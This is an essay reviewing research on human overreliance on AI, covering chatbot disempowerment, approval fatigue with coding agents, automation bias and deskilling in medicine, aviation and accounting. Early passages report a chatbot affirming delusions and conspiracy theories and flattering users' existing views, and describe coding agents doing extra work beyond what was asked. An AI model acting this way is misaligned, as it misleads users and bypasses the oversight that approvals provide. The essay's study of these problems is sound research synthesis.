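Researchers studying ordinary conversations usually don't know which answers are wrong, as the experimenters did, so they have to look for indirect signs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote the paper.

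They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgements that do not reflect one's own values, or acting against those values. They could seldom tell from a transcript what a person valued or did afterwards, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had a Claude model rate each conversation that passed an initial screening. A severe risk of distorted beliefs, for example because the chatbot confirmed a user's delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer.

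The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with about 5% of those about health and wellness and fewer than 1% of those about software development. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest and appeared to send the chatbot's text word for word.

Sharma and colleagues also found signs that harm had already occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, for instance by acting on a conspiracy theory the chatbot had endorsed. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the chatbot had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably underestimates, because users may regret a message without telling the chatbot, and users who never notice a problem won't report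 one. Rating errors could also make the figures too high or too low. When the true rate is below one in a thousand, even a few false alarms per ten thousand conversations change the estimate considerably.

Most of these cases differ from the errors in the experiments because the users had no conflicting view to defend. The chatbot distorted users' beliefs most often by enthusiastically agreeing with what they already thought, and users commonly sought this agreement and built on it. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, they gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings to check whether its chatbot misleads people could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

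The study does not estimate how often people accept wrong answers in general. For example, its initial screening removed purely technical conversations, in which people may well accept faulty code.

### Approval fatigue

Many AI agents that write software ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. As the requests add up, users can stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue."

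*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving AI agents and users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, a setting called "YOLO mode". The alternative was to answer hundreds of permission requests in a session. In 31 cases, some of them among the 80, the request lacked information users needed. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

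These reports show that approving without noticing the danger can have quite different causes. They do not show how often approvals lead to trouble, because they all describe cases where something went wrong. Users who switched on YOLO mode had decided in advance not to receive warnings, so they did not overlook one. That choice might be sensible with a good backup but reckless without one. The users who approved an opaque command could have been paying full attention and still had no way to recognise the danger from the request alone.

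*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Some coding tools let users turn a single approval into permission for a whole session, and someone who grants it may only want the requests to stop. Participants also described agents that did more than asked while staying within their permissions. The agents did not need approval for the extra work, so a user who waited for a request before checking could miss it, a form of omission error.

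Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which even experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save a lot of time and presumably work in most cases, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests do not cover the mistake.

### Whether "bias" is the right word

The word "bias" implies that people depart from what the evidence supports, which they don't do when they follow an adviser who is usually right. Shaw and Nave themselves write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a Wharton Executive Education article about their research, says that deferring to AI may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

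In the mammography experiment, a radiologist who accepted all 40 suggestions in the main set would have been right in 28 cases, or 70%. Based on the figures in the table, inexperienced radiologists were right in about 62% of cases, moderately experienced ones in 64% and very experienced ones in 71%. Most of the radiologists would therefore have scored higher by following the system blindly. They also had reason to think it was right more than 70% of the time, because a system that is wrong 30% of the time has only about a 3% chance of giving ten correct suggestions in a row.

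The most careful group in Shaw and Nave's experiments would also have done better to accept every answer from a chatbot that was right on 95% of such questions. With payment and feedback, these participants overrode 42.3% of wrong answers and 7.8% of right ones, a ratio of about 5.4. By the formula for when review beats automatic acceptance, people with these rates improve on a chatbot only if it is right less than about 84% of the time. The true threshold is lower, because some participants who rejected a wrong answer replaced it with another wrong answer.

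Experiments also contain far more errors than most people meet in practice. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, made the AI wrong on 12 of 90 chest X-rays. Test sets also often contain an unusually high proportion of cancers, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they call something suspicious when cancers are more common.

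Some researchers also apply the term "automation bias" too freely. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging study with trainee radiologists, counts any answer that matches the AI's incorrect suggestion as automation bias, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake without the AI.

These objections show that people can be right to follow a system most of the time, and that experiments may mislead about how many errors get through. They are a weaker reason to dismiss the share of errors that people miss. Suppose a reviewer misses 80% of wrong outputs, however common they are. She lets through 24 errors per 100 cases if 30% of outputs are wrong, and 0.8 if 1% are. If the attentional account is correct, though, the share missed would rise as errors became rarer, so experiments with many errors could make people look more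 vigilant than they are at work.

Deference is also less reasonable when the grounds for it are weak. The radiologists had received ten correct suggestions on the same task, but people sometimes defer with less evidence than that. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes how people take success in one area as evidence of competence in another, and gives the example of someone who turns to a companion chatbot during a mental health crisis.

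Participants' behavior in Shaw and Nave's third experiment is harder to explain as sensible deference. After each question, participants in the feedback group learned whether their answer was right, and they could see that the chatbot was sometimes wrong. They still followed more than half of its wrong answers. Seven questions may be too few to learn from, and some participants probably could not solve the problems themselves. But Shaw and Nave had expected that if people were simply judging the chatbot by its accuracy, feedback would considerably narrow the gap between participants' accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice, and that gap remained large.

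The term "automation bias" may be too narrow, because people may be overly influenced by advice in general. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. Even so, a single automated system can mislead far more people than a mistaken colleague can.

### How far the second premise holds

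The second premise of the argument for critical resilience is that users often fail to notice when a system is wrong. This has good experimental support if it means that users miss a large share of the system's errors. Radiologists and members of the public followed wrong advice in large numbers, and participants in both the eye-tracking study and Shaw and Nave's experiments did worse with it than without it. The premise does not require these people to have been irrational, because a radiologist can miss a tumour while sensibly trusting a good system.

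There is much less evidence about ordinary work. The studies of conversations and agents show that people accept harmful output, but nobody has counted all the wrong outputs in a typical workplace and recorded how many the staff caught. The experimental results also vary too much for an employer to rely on any one figure. Very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion they were given was wrong, more than twice the share for inexperienced radiologists. If that difference comes from years of reading mammograms without such help, a hospital's protection against wrong advice depends partly on whether its radiologists continue to gain and retain that experience.

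## Deskilling: how practised professionals lose skills

Experience helped some radiologists resist a system's wrong suggestions, but even that experience may fade once a system does part of their work, if the third premise of the argument for critical resilience is right.

Deskilling happens when a person or organisation loses a skill through lack of practice. In never-skilling, a trainee never acquires the skill because a system did the work. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) also describes mis-skilling, in which people learn a skill incorrectly from a system's wrong output. This can happen to a consultant as easily as to a student.

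### What a drop in unaided performance can mean

Researchers usually look for deskilling by comparing how well people do a task alone before and after they have worked with an automated system. Suppose a doctor checking patients' bowels found at least one growth in 28% of them last year, before she had detection software. This year, on days when the software is off, she finds at least one growth in 24% of patients.

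An endoscopist who finds fewer growths when she works without detection software may have lost the ability to spot a flat growth against the bowel wall, however hard she looks. In that case, only practice will bring it back. Or she may still have the ability but search less thoroughly when the software is off, because she has got used to it drawing a box around anything suspicious. A word from a colleague might then restore her old detection rate within a day.

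Her patients may also have changed. If she finds growths in 36% of patients over 60 and 15% of younger ones, a drop in the share of older patients from 60% to 50% lowers her overall rate from 27.6% to 25.5%, even though her skill has not changed.

The hospital's statistics look much the same whether doctors have lost ability, are making less effort or are seeing different patients, but the remedies differ. Regular practice without the software would help a doctor who had lost ability, but it would not address a change in patients. Lost ability should develop gradually and show up even in a test where the doctor is trying hard, whereas lapsed effort can start and end quickly. Having the same doctor examine the same images before and after working with the software rules out a change in cases. Few studies have been able to check for all three explanations.

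### Hand skills and reasoning skills in pilots

*Ontological deskilling* (2026) summarises accounts that attribute deskilling among physicians to a lack of practice, the same cause Bainbridge described in plant operators. How quickly a skill fades depends on the kind of skill, and the best evidence on this comes from aviation.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, describe a 1971 experiment in which pilots trained to proficiency in instrument flying, went four months without flying and then took another test. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of completed steps, picturing the aircraft's position, doing mental arithmetic and recognising abnormal situations.

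Those pilots had not flown at all, whereas airline pilots fly constantly. They can switch the automation off now and then, and they are supposed to monitor it, which might be enough practice. To test this, Casner and colleagues observed 16 active Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each, in a simulator for about five hours. A copilot working for the experimenters carried out orders but offered no advice.

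The pilots' hand-flying was largely intact. When they flew the arrival without the autopilot or the display that shows pilots where to steer, they went off course on 1 of 48 assignments and strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude on 5. With the autopilot on, the figures were 0 and 1, and the difference could be due to chance. Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying without both the autopilot and the display.

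The pilots did much worse at navigation. They had to find their way by radio beacon instead of using the flight computer, and none of them practised this even occasionally. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, three descended below the permitted minimum and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. Their errors came from failing to consult the chart, establish where they were and work out what came next.

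The experimenters also made instruments fail and disabled the system that would have warned the crew. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked the other altimeters and 12 strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings were wrong throughout the cockpit, 15 pilots let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

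One plausible reason for the contrast is that a pilot who is steering can see the needle drift, correct it and see the result at once. Nothing prompts a pilot to look at the chart, and an error may only become apparent some miles later. Casner and colleagues put more weight on attention. They asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose thoughts strayed from the flight more often made more navigation errors. Mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation between pilots. They suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow the automation closely and lose them if they let their minds wander. But the study had only 16 pilots, and the correlation may simply mean that inattentive pilots make more mistakes.

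A larger gap in the study is that nobody had tested these pilots before they got used to automation. Some may never have been good at sorting out contradictory instruments, and those who practised such problems in their airline's training did no better than the rest. The 1971 experiment has before-and-after measurements, but its pilots had stopped flying altogether. Together, the two studies are fairly solid evidence that procedural reasoning needs regular use and that well-learned hand skills last longer without practice.

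This partly corrects Bainbridge, who expected operators to lose manual skill as well as knowledge. Manual skill can still decline, however. A Polish colonoscopy study discussed below cites research from 2016 in which heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual flying.

Medical diagnosis resembles pilots' fault-finding more than their steering, because a doctor must decide unprompted what to check next and may not learn of a mistake for months. If the comparison holds, physicians will need to practise diagnostic reasoning more regularly than surgeons need to practise their manual skills. This is an inference from evidence about pilots. The medical evidence so far concerns searching for growths on a moving image, a task that falls between diagnostic reasoning and manual skill.

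### The fall in detection in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so hospitals use the rate to judge doctors' performance. AI detection software marks suspected polyps on the screen, and in a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials it raised the rate by about 8 percentage points.

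*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using it. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021, then switched it on or off according to the date. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In roughly the three months before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In roughly the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients examined without it (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

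Lack of practice is also an unlikely explanation. These doctors still did 648 diagnostic colonoscopies unaided in the later period, and that figure leaves out the first 100 at each centre after the software arrived. People with an average of 27 years' experience would probably not lose an ability in three months while using it on many of their working days. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raises a similar doubt in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), and wonders whether the doctors had only changed their habits.

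Budzyń and colleagues also assume that reliance on the software left the doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the image less while AI was on, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. If they are right, the doctors were making less effort but had not lost their skills, so this was not deskilling in the strict sense.

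A change in patients is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres filled the free slots from their waiting lists. These patients may have had fewer adenomas. Diagnostic colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and Osmani suggests that the extra work may have tired the doctors. This possibility is less worrying, because the screening appointments had gone and the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies.

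Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. They could not adjust for unrecorded factors, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. The detection rate with AI also gives some reason for suspicion, because it was 25.3%, whereas a gain of the size seen in the trials would have raised it well above the earlier 28.4%. Both later rates could be lower because the patients had fewer adenomas or because doctors had become less thorough with and without the software, and these explanations cannot be separated using the available figures.

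The fall was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the difference between these falls could be due to chance. The women account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. Their initial rate was very high, and unusually high figures tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even if nothing has changed. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this regression to the mean may explain the large falls at the two centres with the highest initial rates.

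It is also unclear whether patients were worse off. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. There is no sign of a decline in these numbers, but they are too small to rule out a real one.

In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When software reliably spots polyps, doctors may give less attention to finding them and more to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the software is unavailable or misleading. This is a reasonable account of what could happen, but the study did not measure whether the doctors had got better at anything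 else.

If the fall is real, it also affects how to read trials of the software. In the later period, the Polish doctors did better with AI than without it (25.3% against 22.4%), but no better than they had done in the earlier period. Trials that compare aided and unaided colonoscopies by the same doctors could therefore overstate the software's benefit, because the unaided results come from doctors whom the software has made less careful.

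Budzyń and two co-authors call their own study hypothesis-generating in a reply to van de Sande and other correspondents. Sánchez grades the medical evidence and counts a single before-and-after comparison as a "signal", one step below a demonstrated finding. That grade seems right, and later studies give more reason for caution.

### No fall in Norway or Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients in the first period, 26.7% in the second and 27.2% in the third. Three of the six did better at the end than at the start and three did worse.

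The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. An analysis that allows for differences between doctors finds practically no change between the first and last phases. The unadjusted rate may have ended higher because doctors with high rates did a larger share of the final colonoscopies. Three of the seven did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase, so this part of the study provides little evidence about whether trainees learn from the software.

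*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied one centre in Japan from 2021 to 2023, where half of the examination rooms had AI. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and used running totals to track adenoma detection over time. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of 25% or more improved, while those who had started lower showed no significant change.

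| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less so | One centre, no novices |
| Unaided work compared | Before AI, and on days without it | Before AI, and after its removal | In rooms without AI, over time |
| Length of study | 6 months | 3½ years | 3 years |
| What counted as a detection | Any adenoma or cancer | Any polyp of 5 mm or more | Any adenoma |
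| Change in unaided detection | 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% to 27.2% (experienced doctors) | No decline |

The Norwegian result for experienced doctors does not rule out deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The ratio compares the odds of finding a polyp after AI with the odds before, so 1 means no change. From a starting detection rate of 28.3%, the lower end of the interval would mean a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland, and the upper end would mean a rise to just under 31%.

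The Polish study's odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89, so a true value of about 0.8 would fit both studies. By a standard calculation that ignores differences between doctors, the Norwegian study had enough colonoscopies for roughly a 90% chance of detecting a six-point fall, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a three-point fall. That study is therefore fairly good evidence against a large lasting loss but weak evidence against a modest one.

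The two studies also counted different things. The Norwegian study counted polyps that the doctor estimated to be at least 5 mm, while the Polish study counted adenomas of any size that a laboratory had identified. If doctors had stopped noticing tiny growths but still found larger ones, detection would fall by the Polish measure and stay the same by the Norwegian one. The steady count of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this explanation, although neither study tested it.

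Pedersen and colleagues instead emphasise timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The effect may therefore fade once doctors give up the software, which would again suggest reduced effort rather than lost ability. A short dip in Norway could also have gone unnoticed, because the experienced doctors averaged 174 colonoscopies each in the last phase, and a few poor weeks at the start would barely affect the overall result.

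The explanation has two weaknesses. First, doctors at the Japanese centre apparently also alternated between working with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not decline. Second, the Polish doctors did not have more exposure to AI than the Norwegians, although Pedersen and colleagues suppose that it affected them more strongly. The experienced Norwegians each did about 181 colonoscopies with AI, while the Polish doctors averaged about 39 in the period analysed, not counting screening examinations or the first 100 at each centre.

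How much the doctors relied on the software may matter more than how often it was on. In Norway, the software made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors even while they were using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to it, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. People who pay little attention to an aid lose little when it is removed, so the Norwegian study may have barely tested deskilling among experienced doctors.

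The Japanese study also has weaknesses. Three years is long enough for doctors to improve through experience, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy reduces the detection* (2026), notes that doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. Chance is an unlikely explanation, as the letter argues, but matching can miss relevant differences between patients, and those with cancer may have ended up more often in the rooms without AI. If the software does distract doctors, a steady adenoma detection rate could conceal a decline in the detection of more serious growths.

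### Accountants without their software

Polish and Norwegian doctors still did colonoscopies themselves, with or without a box on the screen, but software that does a whole task leaves its users much less practice. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an IT service firm that had automated its accounting for fixed assets (long-lived property, such as machinery, whose recorded value falls over the years). The software seemed to work well, but management decided to discontinue it.

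The accountants could not do the task without the software, and the firm's clients had serious problems as a result, according to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, which interviewed Rinta-Kahila. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a later paper on the case by Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues, traces the loss to complacency among the staff and across the organisation. People paid less attention to what the software was doing, to maintaining their own skills and to whether the output was right. These lapses can easily make one another worse, since an accountant who no longer follows a calculation will struggle to judge its result.

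Workers and managers may not notice such a loss while it is happening. As long as the software produces acceptable figures, nobody has to find out who could produce them without it. Staff may therefore be sincere but mistaken when they tell an employer that they still have the skill. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that even afterwards, the accounting manager considered the software highly beneficial and thought that complacency had caught his team off guard.

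The accountants' case is a clearer example of lost ability than the Polish one. The task had not changed, and the accountants had good reason to try hard because their clients were in difficulty. But nobody had measured their skills beforehand, so the case cannot show how much each person had forgotten. Some may have joined after the software arrived and never learned the task, in which case the firm lost the skill when their predecessors left.

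The researchers also chose the firm because something had gone wrong there, so the case shows that an organisation can lose a skill without noticing, but not how often this happens. The loss may not have been permanent, since the 2018 paper also examines how the employees and the company recovered. Losing skills is a problem when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand, but *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* accepts that firms must let obsolete skills go if they want the benefits of automation.

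### What a decisive trial would need

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for one period with AI and one without it, in random order. This design handles differences between doctors well, but it assumes that the effects of the first period wear off before the second begins. If AI causes a lasting loss of ability, doctors who start with it will still be affected during their period without it, and the comparison will understate the harm.

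A safer design would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for every colonoscopy over a year and others to use none. Researchers would then turn the software off for everyone and compare the two groups in the first weeks and again some months later. A gap that closed within days would suggest that the doctors who had used AI had been making less effort, while one that closed only with practice would suggest that they had lost skill.

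To rule out a change in patients, all the doctors could search the same recorded colonoscopies for polyps before and after the year. Recordings do not test how well someone handles the camera, so a second doctor should also re-examine some of the patients straight away and count the polyps the first one missed. The recordings would also help show whether doctors had lost skill or were making less effort. Doctors who do as well as ever when they know they are being tested, but find fewer polyps in their daily work, still have the skill.

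Such a trial would need about 3,400 unaided colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 25%, and more to account for differences between doctors. It would also need a control group of doctors who do not yet rely on AI, and they will be harder to recruit as the software spreads.

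## Skills that are never learned

Never-skilling may be harder to correct than deskilling. At the IT service firm that withdrew its accounting software, an accountant who had once done the calculations by hand might have regained much of the skill through practice. A colleague who joined after the software arrived would have had to learn the task from the beginning, perhaps with nobody left to teach her.

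A newcomer who has only ever seen the finished figures may also not realise that she lacks a skill because, unlike someone who has lost it, she cannot remember the work being easier. Using AI may make it harder still to judge one's own ability. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which people using tools such as ChatGPT scored higher on logical reasoning tests than people working alone, but consistently overestimated how well they had done.

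Novices have no earlier performance to measure against, so researchers studying never-skilling have to compare novices who trained with a system to similar novices who trained without it. These comparisons are easier to randomise than studies of deskilling, because novices are plentiful and have no established way of working to give up. The evidence on never-skilling therefore includes several randomised experiments, whereas the colonoscopy studies of deskilling were not randomised.

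### Performance during practice and learning that lasts

Performance is how well people do a task while practising, with whatever help they have, while learning is what they can still do later without that help. Suppose one student does 20 fraction problems with an app that supplies the answers, and gets them all right. Another works alone, gets 12 right and goes back over the other eight to find her mistakes. The student with the app performed better, but the one who worked alone may well do better in a test next week, because she has practised the steps the test requires.

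The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that slow people down during practice but help them remember. Difficulty does not always help. A student who is hopelessly stuck may learn more from a worked solution.

A manager who sees only finished work cannot tell how much its author has learned. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, says in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* that people can perform at a high level by "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing those skills. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites a study that compared AI to an "exoskeleton" because it let consultants without technical training do data science tasks, but they lost that ability when they lost access to AI.

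Those consultants did not necessarily lose anything by using AI, since they could not do the tasks beforehand either. To show never-skilling, a study must also show that people would have learned more without the system.

### Software engineers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin tested this with 52 programmers, in research supported by Anthropic. The participants used the programming language Python at least once a week, and more than half had coded for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once.

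Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and could search the web and read instructions. Half could also consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete, correct code for both tasks. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

Anthropic's summary gives average quiz scores of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without it. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, but neither gap is likely to be due to chance. Participants with AI took about 23 minutes on average and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did.

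The largest gap was on questions that asked participants to find and diagnose errors in code, perhaps because the group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. People who check AI-written code need this skill to catch its mistakes. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, so another trial would need to confirm the pattern.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted participants with AI by how they had used it:

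| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
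| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. The 86% figure is the average of only two people. These results suggest that using AI to understand the work might not reduce learning. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and their choices may reflect how well they were already doing. Someone who grasps Trio quickly can ask about a concept and fix the remaining errors herself, while someone who is lost may keep pasting in broken code. The people who repeatedly asked for fixes took longest and scored lowest, as one would expect if they had struggled from the start.

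The trial lasted about an hour and the quiz followed immediately, so the results cannot show whether the participants with AI would have caught up after a month of using Trio. All participants were also paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to stop and learn. Engineers with deadlines are in a similar position, but students usually have more time.

Participants with AI rated their own learning lower than those without it did, so they had some idea that they were missing something, but they may not have been able to name the concepts they had failed to grasp. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents and tools that complete code automatically, because users do not have to formulate a question, but they did not test this.

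### When the help disappears

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people have AI help for a few minutes and then lose it. They recruited 1,222 US adults online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, and analysed results from 1,058. Participants assigned to AI could consult GPT-5, which had each problem and its solution in advance, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem.

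| Experiment | Solved alone: after AI | Solved alone: no AI before | Skipped: after AI | Skipped: no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with a pretest, 585 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, 168 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but anyone with AI could pass this test by copying answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI became available and used those scores to decide whom to exclude. The gap between the groups in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the smaller figure is the more trustworthy estimate for fractions.

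Giving up more often explains part of the gap. Even if participants would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would account for about half of the gap in each experiment, and wrong answers for the rest. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

These adults had presumably learned fractions at school, and 15 minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have erased that knowledge. The group without AI had more practice immediately beforehand, which may have refreshed their memory. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers also make people expect problems to take less time, so that working alone feels more laborious, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. The experiments did not test either explanation. Participants also knew that their pay did not depend on correct answers, so they could skip problems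 without losing money. An examinee or a doctor would have more reason to persist.

Reduced effort could therefore explain much of the drop, as it could with the Polish colonoscopies. Liu and colleagues tested people only right after removing the AI, and say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

Participants in the second experiment reported how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of the problems, the 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and the 12% who said they had not used it solved 89%. Comparing people by how they chose to use AI can be misleading. This last group had worked alone, just like the participants who never had an assistant, yet they did 12 percentage points better. They were probably more capable or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups' scores on three easy pretest problems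 did not differ significantly. The people who asked for hints may have had a similar advantage over those who asked for answers.

A school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), assigned students different kinds of help. In Liu and colleagues' summary, high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, and a version that guided them with hints partly reduced the harm. Because the students did not choose their help, this is stronger evidence that the type of help matters than a comparison of students who chose their own. It gives less support for hints themselves, since a chatbot that only reduces the harm may still leave students no better off than ordinary practice would.

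Some evidence also suggests that the effect can last. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study AI with or without ChatGPT. Dolan (2026) reports in *ChatGPT acts as a "cognitive crutch" that weakens memory, new research suggests* that, weeks later, those who had used it tended to remember less.

### Learners who did as well or better with AI

Some learners gain from AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 participants took supervised tests. Those with access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without it, and most of the gain remained after a week. Of these, participants who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use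 it. These participants, too, chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison between them is less reliable than the overall result.

In another experiment in the review, by Fan and colleagues, ChatGPT improved the essays of people who used it but made no detectable difference to how much they learned. These users also monitored their own work less. With 117 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a modest gain or loss in learning.

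A widely cited meta-analysis claimed that ChatGPT improves learning, but it no longer adds to the favourable evidence. Springer Nature retracted it in April 2026 because of discrepancies in the analysis, as Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports. The retraction does not show that ChatGPT harms learning.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI detection software and three who had learned without it. Each had to complete at least 500 supervised procedures. The researchers then looked at each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI after training. Surprisingly, the doctors trained with AI found at least one adenoma in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They also found sessile lesions, which are flatter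 and easier to miss, in 12.5% of patients, against 7.1%.

The study covers six thousand patients but compares only six doctors. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' adenoma detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so a five-point difference between two groups of three could easily reflect which doctors were in each group. Even if all three doctors trained with AI had outperformed the other three, chance alone would produce that ranking once in 20 times. The researchers also used past hospital records and did not randomly assign the doctors to their training. The result justifies a larger trial, but it is weak evidence that training with AI produces better endoscopists.

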